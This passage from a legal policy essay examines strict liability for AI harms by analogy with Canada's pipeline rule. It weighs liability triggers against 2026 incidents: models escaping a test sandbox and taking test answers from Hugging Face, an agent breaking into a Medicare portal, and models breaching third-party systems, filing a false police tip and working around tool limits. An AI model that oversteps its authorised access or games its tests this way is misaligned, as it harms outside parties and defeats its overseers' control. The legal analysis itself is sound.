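Strict liability claims over the chatbot and the image reader would probably fail under either Restatement. A claim over the agent has a better chance, but the clinic might lose even if a court agreed that testing such agents is abnormally dangerous. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied this kind of liability to injuries and property damage, not to financial loss and stolen data. He thinks they could extend it, especially if a computer break-in led to physical harm. Extending it to a corrupted booking database would be harder. The pipeline statute avoids this problem because it covers any "actual loss or damage".

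### Does serious risk remain after reasonable care?

Porcaro bases his argument on developers' own reports that their models are getting better at exploiting security flaws and that safeguards are imperfect, because users can type anything and the same input can produce different outputs. Some risk to other people's computers therefore remains whatever the developer does, just as blasting always carries some risk that debris will land in the wrong place.

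Deven Desai, a professor of business law, reaches a similar conclusion in The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026). He starts from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, comparing the mill owner whose reservoir burst to a developer that loses control of a program it tried to keep in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. Desai adds that the industry's own admissions would help claimants. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it described extraordinary risks from its models at length. However, companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a filing, so the filing is weak evidence of how likely the harm is.

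The accidents so far also give advocates of liability without fault less support than they need. Porcaro calls OpenAI's breakout a perfect example, but he also describes it as a test with few safeguards, so it does not show what stronger ones would have prevented. The British Columbia Law Institute cites a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, on a route that the developer's cars had completed safely 50,000 times. The software could recognise a pedestrian or a bicycle but not a woman walking her bicycle. A long safety record can therefore reveal little about an unfamiliar situation. But the human test driver was looking at her phone and might have prevented the death by watching the road.

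The better argument for residual risk is the general one that nobody can test a system against every situation it will meet, and systems that choose their own methods will meet more of them. This argument is strong for an agent with internet access and the skill to break into computers, but much weaker for an airline's chatbot, since the airline can restrict the topics it covers and honour what it wrongly promises customers. The risk also depends on the setting. The Institute mentions Tessa, a chatbot that replaced a helpline for people with eating disorders and reportedly gave them advice that encouraged unhealthy eating. Tessa was technically much like a customer-service chatbot, but its users were far easier to harm.

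Liability without fault is harder to justify for the image reader because its errors replace human errors. Suppose radiologists working alone miss 10 of every 100 cancers, and radiologists using the program miss 8. The program causes some of those 8. If its maker must pay for them without fault, while a radiologist pays only for negligence, the safer method carries a legal cost that the more dangerous one does not. Ryan Abbott, a legal scholar whose criticisms the Institute's committee largely accepted, similarly objects that treating AI as inherently dangerous ignores its benefits where it outperforms people. His objection is persuasive for systems that take over an existing task, but an agent that breaks into a dental clinic during a test isn't replacing a person who would have done the same thing less safely.

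### Common use

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares the development of frontier AI to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger, activities that are dangerous and uncommon. The comparison is plausible for training, since only a few companies train frontier models, but much less plausible for deployed AI, which is already common. In 2026 programmers routinely use coding agents, other people use personal agents that send messages for them, and one social platform for agents claimed more than a million registered agent accounts.

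A developer can't be denied the argument that AI is in common use just because few companies run the models. The third Restatement's commentary treats gas mains as in common use, even where a single company operates them, because they reach most buildings in a community. AI services that reach much of the public would seem to qualify as well.

Desai recognises the problem and thinks lawyers could still make a strong case against rogue AI systems that are unavailable to most people. That argument might cover the agent that harmed the clinic, if the developer had not yet released it. But the same model could become common within a month of its release without becoming any safer, and the test would then exempt it just as many more people became exposed to it.

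The usual defence of the requirement is reciprocity. Drivers impose similar risks on one another, so none of them has a special claim to compensation when nobody was careless. The clinic may well use AI to book appointments, but it puts no developer's servers at risk, so the risk is not reciprocal. Shavell (2018), an economist of law, calls the requirement a serious mistake because it exempts dangerous activities merely for being common. He argues that strict liability would reduce accidents from common activities too, partly because people who have to pay for harm would do less of what causes it.

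If Shavell is right, legislatures should ignore this premise, as Parliament did for pipelines. American courts are less free to do so, and the White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Without a new statute, most victims of deployed AI would have to prove negligence or a defect.

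### What victims can do for themselves

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) distinguishes a company's customers from strangers. Customers who are harmed can demand compensation or take their business elsewhere, which gives the company some reason to protect them. Strangers like the clinic lack this leverage because they never chose the developer and have no business to withdraw.

The clinic could not have fixed a flaw that nobody knew about, but it could have kept recent backups. If half of its C$80,000 loss arose because its last backup was a year old, it seems unfair to charge the developer for all of it. A legislature could let courts reduce a careless victim's award. Strict liability can also exclude people who accept the danger. The model jury instruction in Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities* has optional wording for someone who knew of the danger and voluntarily took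 part. That might bar a claim by a business that knowingly ran a risky agent on its own computers, but not one by the clinic.

An airline's customer can often check a chatbot's answer against the published policy. However, *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court rejected Google's argument that users could check its AI search summaries for themselves. The court held Google liable because it regarded the summaries as an expression of the company's own business, and it did not have to find that search engines are dangerous.

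A patient, by contrast, cannot check a scan at all, but being unable to protect oneself is not enough to justify strict liability. A patient under anaesthetic cannot supervise the surgeon either, and still has to prove negligence if the operation goes wrong. This inability matters most for people like the clinic's owners, who also had no say in whether to run the risk.

### Who has the evidence?

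People harmed by AI can face two problems of proof, which advocates of strict liability often treat as one. Sometimes the evidence exists but the defendant has it. In a lawsuit over the dismissal of teachers in Houston, for example, the supplier of the software used to rate them withheld its algorithms and source code from the teachers and the school district. According to the British Columbia Law Institute, the supplier gave the teachers' expert very limited access after a subpoena.

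In other cases the evidence does not exist. Deep Patient, a program that predicts disease, learned from the health records of 704,587 patients. It became very accurate for certain diseases, but its designers do not know why. If it made a harmful mistake, a court could order the designers to hand over every document and still not learn the reason.

Despite this second problem, a court can still assess negligence, which is about what people did. It can decide whether a developer tested and monitored its system properly without knowing why the system produced a particular output. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Opacity is a bigger obstacle to proving causation, because the victim must also show that better testing would probably have prevented the harm.

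The difficulty also depends on how the AI is used. When an airline's chatbot misstates a policy, the customer has the conversation and anyone can compare it with the policy. When a program misses a tumour, the scan still exists and another radiologist can read it. Someone harmed by an AI agent faces more difficulty, because the agent may have taken thousands of steps across many computers, and the developer has the logs.

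Even perfect evidence would not help if nobody knew what counts as reasonable care. *How Should AI Liability Work*, an essay that warns that tort liability could halt software's dynamism, points out that lawyers have long struggled to define a standard of care for software developers. This difficulty is awkward for the essay's position because, as Open Casebook's teaching materials *Strict Liability* suggest, strict liability may be most useful where the right way of doing something is hard to establish.

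Weil's broader objection is that courts applying negligence consider too few of a defendant's choices. If the driver of a sport utility vehicle hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects them to ask equally narrow questions about AI, such as whether the developer used well-established safety techniques, and not whether it should have built such a system at all. The clinic's developer would do well under that approach, because a court could see all of its records and still not consider its most important decision, which was to build the system.

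### A narrower form of strict liability

Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, Senate Bill 358, that would make developers liable without fault in some cases. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities through fraudulent emails and hides this from the user, who has no way of knowing. To hold the developer liable under current law, the victims must identify a precaution the developer should have taken that would have prevented the theft, which may be impossible.

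Under the bill, they would have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort, a civil wrong, if a person had done it. They would also have to show that neither the user nor any company that had modified the system intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then pay. For torts that require a state of mind, such as an intention to deceive, a court would presume that the AI had the state of mind the court would infer if a person had acted similarly. The developer could try to rebut that presumption.

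The clinic would probably win under this rule, because a person who broke into its computers and corrupted its database would have committed a tort. A patient whose tumour the image reader missed would win only if a human radiologist would have been negligent to miss it. The bill therefore imposes no liability for errors that a careful person might also make.

The British Columbia Law Institute's committee considered Abbott's related idea that courts should judge an AI system's behaviour by the standard for a person in its place. It objected that reasonableness is a human concept and that AI makes different mistakes from people. An AI system may fail to recognise a pedestrian because she is walking a bicycle, a mistake no attentive driver would make. The committee expected courts to call all such errors unreasonable, which would move the rule towards strict liability. This objection is serious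 for driving and diagnosis but much weaker for hacking and fraud, which are wrongs whatever the reasoning behind them.

### Making those who profit pay

David Vladeck, an early advocate of strict liability for self-driving cars, argued that innocent victims should not bear losses that nobody can explain, and that the companies that create AI systems can absorb the cost or spread it among their customers through prices. He also thought that strict liability would avoid expensive arguments over fault and make the law more predictable.

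This is a good reason to make the developer pay rather than the clinic, but it applies to nearly every business. A bakery profits from its shop and can raise the price of bread, yet a customer who slips on its wet floor generally has to show that the bakery was careless. Once there is another reason to drop fault, such as unusual danger, looking at who profits can help us decide who should pay.

Weil draws a comparison with pollution. He argues that companies should pay for the harm their pollution does, even if they are producing something as useful as steel or electricity. Kheterpal (2024), in *Choosing the appropriate standard of liability for Artificial Intelligence-related harms*, a master's thesis at McGill University, also draws on environmental law, using the "polluter pays" principle as one guide to dividing liability for AI among the parties involved. These are the closest parallels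 to the pipeline argument. Participants in the debate most often compare AI to dynamite and wild animals, and do not seem to have discussed the Canadian pipeline rule itself.

### The case for keeping fault

The British Columbia committee rejected strict liability partly because it thought that companies would have less incentive to improve their standards if they had to pay however careful they were. One organisation that responded to the consultation disagreed, because a company can still save money by having fewer accidents. The committee accepted this "to an extent" but thought that the chance of avoiding liability altogether was a stronger incentive. That is doubtful, because a developer that pays C$80,000 for each break-in saves C$80,000 by preventing one, whether or not a court would have required the precaution.

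The committee also feared that insurers would charge unaffordable premiums or refuse cover. Victims might then win judgments that nobody could pay, and only the largest technology companies could afford to stay in the field. The pipeline rule addresses part of this worry by requiring proof of funds, but requiring insurance does little if no insurer will sell it.

A further objection was that nobody agrees on which AI systems are "high-risk". In 2020 the European Parliament had proposed strict liability for the operators of such systems, but the committee considered the definition rather vague. The pipeline statute avoids this problem because it applies to anyone who holds a federal authorization for a pipeline, so a court does not have to decide whether a given pipe is dangerous. AI has no comparable authorization to determine who is covered.

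Bucholz and Yu, two Canadians whose proposal the Institute describes, would instead make liability depend on delegation. They favour strict or vicarious liability where someone lets a system act entirely on its own, and negligence where a person keeps the final decision. That would separate the agent from the image reader without ranking risks in general. But the stricter rule would also cover the airline's chatbot, since no employee approves each answer. A legislature that wanted to exclude minor harms would still need some test of danger.

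The committee reported in April 2024, and most of its examples were cars, medical programs and chatbots. It agreed with critics who thought that comparisons with escaped wild animals overstated the risk. The July 2026 breakout makes that view harder to defend for agents that can break into computers, but it is not new evidence about programs that read scans.

Some opponents of strict liability worry more about accountability than cost. An article in Lawfare argues that strict liability, like comparisons between AI and wild animals, directs attention away from the people who build the systems. Negligence requires a court to examine what they did. The pipeline rule suggests a partial answer, because a company at fault faces unlimited liability, so claimants with very large losses still have reason to investigate. Nobody would investigate fault for a loss of C$80,000. The *Washington Post* has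 also published a letter on the subject from the libertarian Cato Institute, *Who Should Be Held Liable When AI Causes Harm?* (Londono, 2026).

### Shifting the burden of proof

Lawmakers could instead keep negligence and make it easier to prove. The British Columbia committee first suggested requiring the developer of a complete system to explain, before trial, how the system's behaviour was consistent with reasonable care, or else to disclose enough for the other parties to work out what caused the harm. If the developer did neither, the court could infer negligence.

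Respondents objected that a special duty to disclose might be technically impossible to meet or might breach confidentiality agreements. They added that a company that builds a product around someone else's model may understand the model no better than the victim does. The committee thought courts could protect trade secrets in the usual ways, but it dropped the duty.

Its final recommendation applies at the end of the trial. The victim must prove that the AI system's output caused the harm. The court may then infer that the harm resulted from carelessness by those responsible for the system, if two conditions hold. First, the evidence as a whole neither shows reasonable care nor explains the system's behaviour in a way consistent with reasonable care. Second, the nature of the system makes it unreasonable to expect the victim to identify the particular act or omission responsible. The inference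 does not apply to any defendant found to have taken reasonable care.

The committee stopped short of reversing the burden of proof in every AI case, which it thought would come close to strict liability. The European Commission had gone further on disclosure. Under a directive it proposed in 2022, courts could order the developer or user of a high-risk system to hand over relevant evidence. If a defendant refused, the court would presume that it had breached its duty of care unless it proved otherwise. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the opposite approach, which would give companies immunity from liability in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. That might produce better information about risks, but victims would lose their claims.

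An inference of fault seems a sensible compromise for the image reader. The hospital and the developer know how they tested and used the program, so it is fair to ask them to show it. The inference could also help the clinic if its developer had skipped a test that had a one-in-three chance of catching the agent's behaviour. The clinic might then win even if it could not prove that the test would have made a difference.

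But in the clinic's original case, the developer did everything a careful company would do. It can produce its test results and monitoring records, so court-ordered disclosure strengthens its defence. The clinic still bears the whole C$80,000 loss, whereas a pipeline company with equally good records would have to pay for a spill.

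## Which AI events would count as a spill

A court can apply the pipeline rule without examining how careful the operator was, because oil belongs inside the pipe and it is obvious when oil has leaked into, say, a dental clinic's basement. The requirement that oil escape also separates accidents from ordinary business. A trucking firm that loses its oil contracts to a new pipeline may lose far more than the clinic does, but it has no claim because no oil escaped.

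AI systems have no equivalent of a pipeline's wall. Their developers want most of their output to reach the outside world, and harmful output often looks like harmless output. To copy the pipeline rule, a legislature would have to define some other event that a court could recognise without asking who was careless.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already sorts AI events without asking whether anyone was careless. Its monitor divides news reports into "incidents", in which an AI system has led to harm, and "hazards", in which it plausibly could. A machine-written label in OECD's *US Military Uses Anthropic's Claude AI in Venezuela Attack* (2026) classes the event as a hazard because no actual harm was reported. The label was based only on news coverage, and the attack may well have hurt somebody. That may be good enough for statistics, but a court needs a more definite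 event before it makes one company pay another.

### Three possible triggers

A statute could use any of these three triggers. Who the "responsible company" should be is a separate question.

- The bounds trigger: the responsible company must pay for loss that an AI agent causes by acting outside the bounds its operator authorised.
- The harm-list trigger: the responsible company must pay when an output of its AI system causes death, bodily injury, damage to property or data, or damage to reputation.
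- The threshold trigger: the responsible company must pay for any loss its AI system causes, if the losses from one event exceed C$1 million.

### Agents that break in

The bounds trigger suits the best-known incident well. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that gave them no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and took them from its live database. A court could establish that the models had left the environment OpenAI confined them to without deciding whether a careful company would have left the safeguards on, a question that would probably take up most of a negligence trial.

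Hugging Face would still have to prove its loss. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes rebuilding the affected machines, replacing credentials and bringing in outside forensic specialists. The company found no sign that the intruder had tampered with its public models and datasets.

The same episode shows that AI spills can be hard to count. OpenAI found that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services. A ruptured pipeline causes one release however far the oil spreads. For an escaped agent that harms five companies, a legislature would have to say whether the harm counts as one event or five, because that could affect how much each company recovers under a liability limit and whether their combined losses pass a threshold.

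An earlier break-in fits the bounds trigger just as well. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out a timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information.

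ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the data had been behind a fence, though not a particularly high one, and that the agent had climbed it. "It wasn't asked to," he added. Marles was describing two boundaries, the fence the government had put around its data and the limits of the assignment OpenAI had given the agent. The agent crossed both, so in this case it makes no difference which one the law uses.

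### Whose bounds?

The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) reports that between April and July 2026, Anthropic's models got into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests because the test environments were misconfigured. Anthropic said its models were trying to solve the exercises it had set them throughout. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that in one case, a model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. The article concluded that the model was "behaving exactly as instructed, on a false premise".

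Under the bounds trigger, Anthropic could argue that no agent had gone out of bounds. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, Anthropic also said that a prompt stating clearly which systems were off-limits might have prevented all of the breaches. Vague instructions would therefore strengthen a company's defence, and a developer that gives its agents narrow, carefully written assignments would have more "spills" than one that tells them to use any means they like. A court could correct for this by asking what bounds a reasonable company would have set, but it would then be deciding negligence again.

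The bounds trigger also separates incidents that look almost the same from outside. On 18 July a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely indicating that it might have information about one of them. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Filling in the form was arguably what Anthropic had asked for.

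Anthropic's tests also sent 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic described a model that submitted forms on an unnamed government website instead of stopping before submission. If those were the visa applications, the model exceeded its instructions, so they would count as a release while the false homicide tip would not. Neither a detective nor a visa officer could have discovered that difference from the forms.

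A better draft would use a boundary that the victim controls. Under this rule, which could be called a permission trigger, the responsible company must pay for loss that an AI agent causes by entering, altering or using a computer system without permission from whoever controls it. The rule covers the cases of Hugging Face, the Medicare portal, Anthropic's three organisations and the dental clinic, regardless of how the developer worded its instructions or what the model believed. This boundary is the closest equivalent to the pipe wall in the pipeline rule, because the company cannot move it to escape liability.

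The parties will sometimes dispute whether the AI had permission. The State Department lets anyone fill in a visa form, but presumably only to apply for a visa. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of misbehaviour, one of which is working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. The owner's terms were clear in that case, but other websites put theirs in conditions that few people read. Even so, what the owner allowed is a much narrower question than what a careful AI developer would have done, and the victim has most of the evidence needed to answer it.

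The same Anthropic report describes models that used outside web services to get around limits on one of their own tools. If those services were open to everyone, the models broke only the developer's rules. The permission trigger would leave such cases to the developer, which seems right.

Under either trigger, the forms would have cost Anthropic little. The police website marked the tip as spam, so no detective received it. Kahn (2026) explains in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that the visa forms were incomplete, and nobody processed them. If detectives had spent a week questioning an innocent man because of the tip, there would have been a real loss to argue about. A fairly broad trigger is therefore less alarming than it looks, because a company pays only for loss, as with a small oil leak on bare ground.

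### Harm without a break-in

Much of the harm that people blame on AI involves no unauthorized access. Suppose an insurer tells an AI agent to find and refuse doubtful claims, and it refuses a valid one. The agent had permission to use every system it touched and did the job it was given, so neither the bounds trigger nor the permission trigger covers the policyholder's loss, however large.

The German ruling on Google's AI search summaries concerns harm of this sort. Google publishes the summaries on its own pages, so nothing had escaped when the court held it liable in June 2026. The court also rejected the defence that people generally know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of summaries, and calculates that this comes to 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That figure counts every Google search as producing a summary, so the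 true number is probably lower, but there would still be too many mistakes to treat each one as a spill, and most of them hurt no one.

The harm-list trigger excludes mistakes that cause no listed harm. It would cover Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler who is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. A court can see that the statement is false and damaging without examining how Google built its system. Under Canadian defamation law, a claimant already generally doesn't have to prove that the publisher was careless, although the publisher has several defences. So a new rule might add little for false statements about named people.

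The harm-list trigger is harder to apply to advice. Suppose a man with chest pain asks a chatbot what to do, it tells him to rest, and he dies of a heart attack that night. If he would otherwise have gone to hospital, the chatbot's answer caused his death. But good advice sometimes ends badly too. The same answer might suit most people who describe the same symptoms, and if the chatbot had sent him to hospital, he might have caught a fatal infection there. Read literally, the trigger makes the company pay in either case.

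Adding "wrong" before "output" would avoid that result, but a court would then have to decide what the chatbot should have answered. The obvious standard is what a careful doctor would have said, so the court would again be judging reasonableness, this time the chatbot's rather than the developer's. The same problem arises when the radiologist's image reader misses a tumour.

Deciding which harms to list is also difficult. The clinic's corrupted database counts as damage to data. Hugging Face's data was mostly copied, so a court might find that nothing was damaged, and Hugging Face would then recover only if the list included unauthorised copying. A customer whom an airline's chatbot misleads about a refund loses only money, but a list that includes financial loss includes almost everything. The pipeline statute can cover any actual loss because so few events qualify as a release. If the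 trigger applies to every output of an AI system, the list of harms has to be short, which excludes many of the people the rule is supposed to help.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and wounded many others. Lawsuits against OpenAI followed. In *OpenAI’s safety pledges in the wake of Tumbler Ridge aren’t AI regulation*, Bélisle-Pipon (2026) recounts that OpenAI had flagged the killer's ChatGPT account months earlier for scenarios involving gun violence. Human moderators reviewed the conversations. Some wanted to tell the police, but others decided against it. OpenAI banned the account without reporting it.

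No AI system broke into anything in this case, so the permission trigger does not apply. The harm-list trigger covers the deaths only if the victims can prove that something ChatGPT wrote months before the shooting helped cause them. The more obvious complaint is that OpenAI's staff knew of a danger and kept quiet. Bélisle-Pipon sees the breakdown as a failure of the institution rather than the technology.

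A claim about that decision is a negligence claim whatever the trigger, because a court has to ask what the moderators knew and whether a reasonable company would have called the police. A legislature could instead make a company pay for any violence by a user whose account it had flagged, but the company would then save the most money by flagging fewer accounts or reporting every one it flagged. Bélisle-Pipon warns that people in distress may stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect it to report them.

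### Deliberate misuse

Other users set out to cause harm and succeed. WDBO, a Florida radio station, carried a report on misuse of Claude that Anthropic found between December 2025 and August 2026. The users included spyware vendors and state-sponsored groups that spread propaganda. Porcaro mentions an earlier case, disclosed in November 2025, in which state-sponsored hackers used Claude to try to break into American government systems.

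An agent that breaks into a computer on a hacker's instructions has stayed within the bounds its operator set, so the bounds trigger doesn't cover the clearest cases of malicious use. The permission trigger covers the break-in, since the computer's owner didn't consent, but not propaganda, which needs no access to anyone's system.

Whether the law should cover misuse of AI depends on which kind of pipeline case it more closely resembles. The pipeline rule has no exception for sabotage, so a company pays even when a stranger blows up its pipe. But the company doesn't pay when a customer pours delivered oil into a river, because that oil did not escape from the pipeline. A hacker who rents a model is more like the customer. The comparison isn't exact, since a developer that runs the model on its own servers handles every request the hacker makes, while a pipeline company has no further contact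 with oil it has delivered.

### Any loss above a threshold

The threshold trigger avoids arguments about bounds, permission and kinds of harm. It is also the only draft that would exclude the dental clinic, whose C$80,000 is far below C$1 million. A lower threshold would include the clinic, but even a high one covers claims that have nothing to do with accidents. For example, a translation agency could lose C$2 million of business because its customers switch to an AI system. Like the trucking firm that lost its contracts to the pipeline, the agency would have lost business to a competitor, and hardly anyone thinks the competitor should have to compensate it. To exclude the agency, the statute would have to define which events count, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

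Another weakness of a loss threshold is that neither side could be sure the no-fault rule applied until somebody had added up the losses, which might take years. A pipeline company knows on the day of a spill that the rule applies. Waiting for a total would defeat the Canadian rule's aim of a prompt response.

A loss threshold makes more sense combined with another trigger than on its own, because it measures only the size of a loss. It could, for example, keep trivial claims out of a special tribunal and leave them to the ordinary courts. A threshold also excludes harm that is large in total but spread too thinly for any one victim to notice.

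### Defects and malfunctions

Making companies pay when an AI system is defective or malfunctions can bring fault back in, as "authorised bounds" can. A legislature might prefer "defective" or "malfunctions" because they suggest a problem with the machine rather than with its maker's conduct. But applying them to software means using the American tests for design defects, which are close to negligence.

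The Hugging Face incident is hard to classify as a defect or a malfunction. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards to find out what its models could do, and the models performed the task extremely well. One could call the models defective because they broke into a third party's database, or the test environment defective because it failed to contain them. According to a WIRED report cited by The Decoder, several security experts saw neither as the main problem and blamed human error in basic security. Anthropic's breaches are similarly hard to classify. In a single sentence, the OECD monitor's label attributes them to both the "malfunction" of the AI systems and the misconfiguration of the test environments, which is a human mistake.

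An engineer can say that a pipe has malfunctioned because everyone agrees what a pipe is for, but a general-purpose AI agent has no comparable specification. To decide whether an agent malfunctioned, a court needs a standard for how it should have behaved. That standard might differ depending on whether the court relies on the developer's documents, industry practice or the judge's own sense of what is reasonable.

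The table applies four of the drafts to the cases. The entries are judgements, since no court has applied any of these tests.

| Case | Bounds | Permission | Harm list | Over C$1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dental clinic (imaginary) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Only if copying data counts | Unknown |
| Medicare portal | Yes | Yes | Only if copying data counts | Unknown |
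| Anthropic's three organisations | Disputed | Yes | Depends on the damage | Unknown |
| False police tip | Disputed | Disputed | No | No |
| Visa forms | Probably | Disputed | No | No |
| Tumbler Ridge | No | No | Only if ChatGPT's output contributed | Yes, if it contributed |
| Google's summary of MacIsaac | No | No | Yes | Unclear |

The permission trigger works best for break-ins and doesn't help with the last two rows. That may be acceptable, since the pipeline rule doesn't cover every harm a pipeline company can cause either, and people it leaves out can still sue in negligence. Liability without fault for bad advice or defamatory summaries would need a separate rule with its own trigger.

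### Finding out that something has happened

People can usually detect an oil spill by its smell and stains, although a small leak under remote land can go unseen for years. An AI agent that copies a file may leave nothing that the victim would notice. In most of the 2026 incidents, the company that ran the agent later found the evidence in its own records.

| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the victim heard from the developer |
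|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic's three organisations | April to July | Anthropic, on 24 July | Anthropic sent notices on 27 July |
| False police tip | 18 July | Anthropic | 7 October |
| Visa forms | May and August | Anthropic | Early October |
| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face | By 21 July |

Hugging Face, the exception, is a technology company with its own AI tools for spotting intruders. It recorded more than 17,000 of the agent's actions and reported the break-in to law enforcement. Yet when it told the public on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI named its own models five days later. It said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* quotes sources who say this took about a week. A dental clinic has no tools for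 spotting intruders and would probably have blamed its corrupted database on a software fault.

According to Anthropic, the two organisations it had managed to reach about its hacking tests had detected nothing. The Australian government had not detected the Medicare breach either. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach in late September and dated it to 18 July, a month later than the date in the tabled documents. OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording the incident internally, then emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message almost 36 hours later. Another week passed before the prime minister's office heard. Officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police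 criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. By the dates in the table, it took 81 days.

The volume of records caused some of the delay. OpenAI's review covered billions of test and training runs. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million, about 2%, for closer review. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that in both cases the company that caused the incident held the main evidence and reviewed it only after something else prompted it to. The firm also says that the victims in both cases failed to notice the intrusions, but Hugging Face did notice. In an August letter, Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked Anthropic whether anyone had seen unusual activity before its review began on 23 July, and who, if anyone, had been responsible for checking the network logs. Anthropic had not answered the first question by then.

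None of these delays is long enough to defeat a claim under the Canadian deadlines. The greater risk is that a victim never learns of the incident. A pipeline company can seldom hide a large spill, but an AI developer that discovers a break-in from its own logs may be the only one who knows about it. Under a no-fault rule, telling the victim comes close to admitting liability.

The White House has tried to deal with this by demanding disclosure. In early October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa forms and the false tip, the task force issued a statement: "Companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models." It also demanded swift action to "remedy any and all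 harm" and warned that it would not tolerate delay, but specified no consequences (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). A week later, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the task force had begun its work. Kahn called the demand the closest the administration had come to requiring anything of AI companies.

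As written, the duty to remedy all harm resembles the pipeline rule because it does not mention fault. But it gives victims no right to sue, and the statement lets companies decide what counts as an "incident". Anthropic considered its October cases much less severe than its earlier ones and said they had minimal real-world impact. A company less willing to publicize such cases might have decided that they were not incidents. The permission trigger could supply a definition. A developer would have to tell the owner of any system that its agent had entered without permission, whether or not the developer thought the intrusion had done harm.

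A legislature would also have to give companies a reason to look for break-ins. One way would be to treat concealment, or a failure to keep and check logs, as fault, so that the company lost its limit on liability. The administration later seemed to prefer leniency. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an item on a software vendor's website, the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. Such leniency might lead companies to disclose more break-ins, and it need not reduce victims' compensation if it covers only regulators' penalties.

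## Who would pay: developer, deployer or publisher of open weights

When a federally regulated pipeline leaks, the victims know whom to claim from, because one company holds the authorization and the Act makes that company liable. An AI agent can involve half a dozen companies and people. One company trains the model, another may fine-tune it (train it further for a particular job), and a third builds an application around it. A cloud provider supplies the computers, a business uses the application, and an employee types the instructions. Axios points out that several of them could share responsibility for the same harm. Eastland notes that both the developer and the user shape what a model does, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible.

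A legislature can decide in advance who pays by channelling liability, which means assigning it by law to one named party, whoever else contributed to the harm. Laws on nuclear accidents generally bar victims from suing anyone else. The pipeline rule is less strict. It channels the no-fault claim to the pipeline company but lets the company seek compensation from a careless builder, so the company may not bear the final cost.

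In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had trained the models and was running them, so it was both developer and deployer. Whether the developer or the deployer should pay matters when someone other than the developer runs the model.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule operations. A firm with six employees built the agent on a large developer's model, which runs on the developer's servers. One operation clashes with the patient's dental appointment. The agent searches the hospital's email, finds a password that a dentist once sent to a colleague, and logs in to the dental clinic's booking system to move the appointment. This corrupts the database, which costs the clinic C$80,000.

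All three organisations contributed to the loss. The developer's model tends to use any password it finds. The firm gave the agent access to the whole mailbox, though the agent needed only the calendar. The hospital had switched off a setting that required staff to approve each change. The clinic never gave the agent permission to enter its system, so a no-fault rule that applies to entry without permission would cover the loss, but who pays still has to be decided.

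### Making the developer pay

Under the simplest design, the clinic collects C$80,000 from the model's developer and nobody else owes anything. The Trump administration leans towards this design. According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

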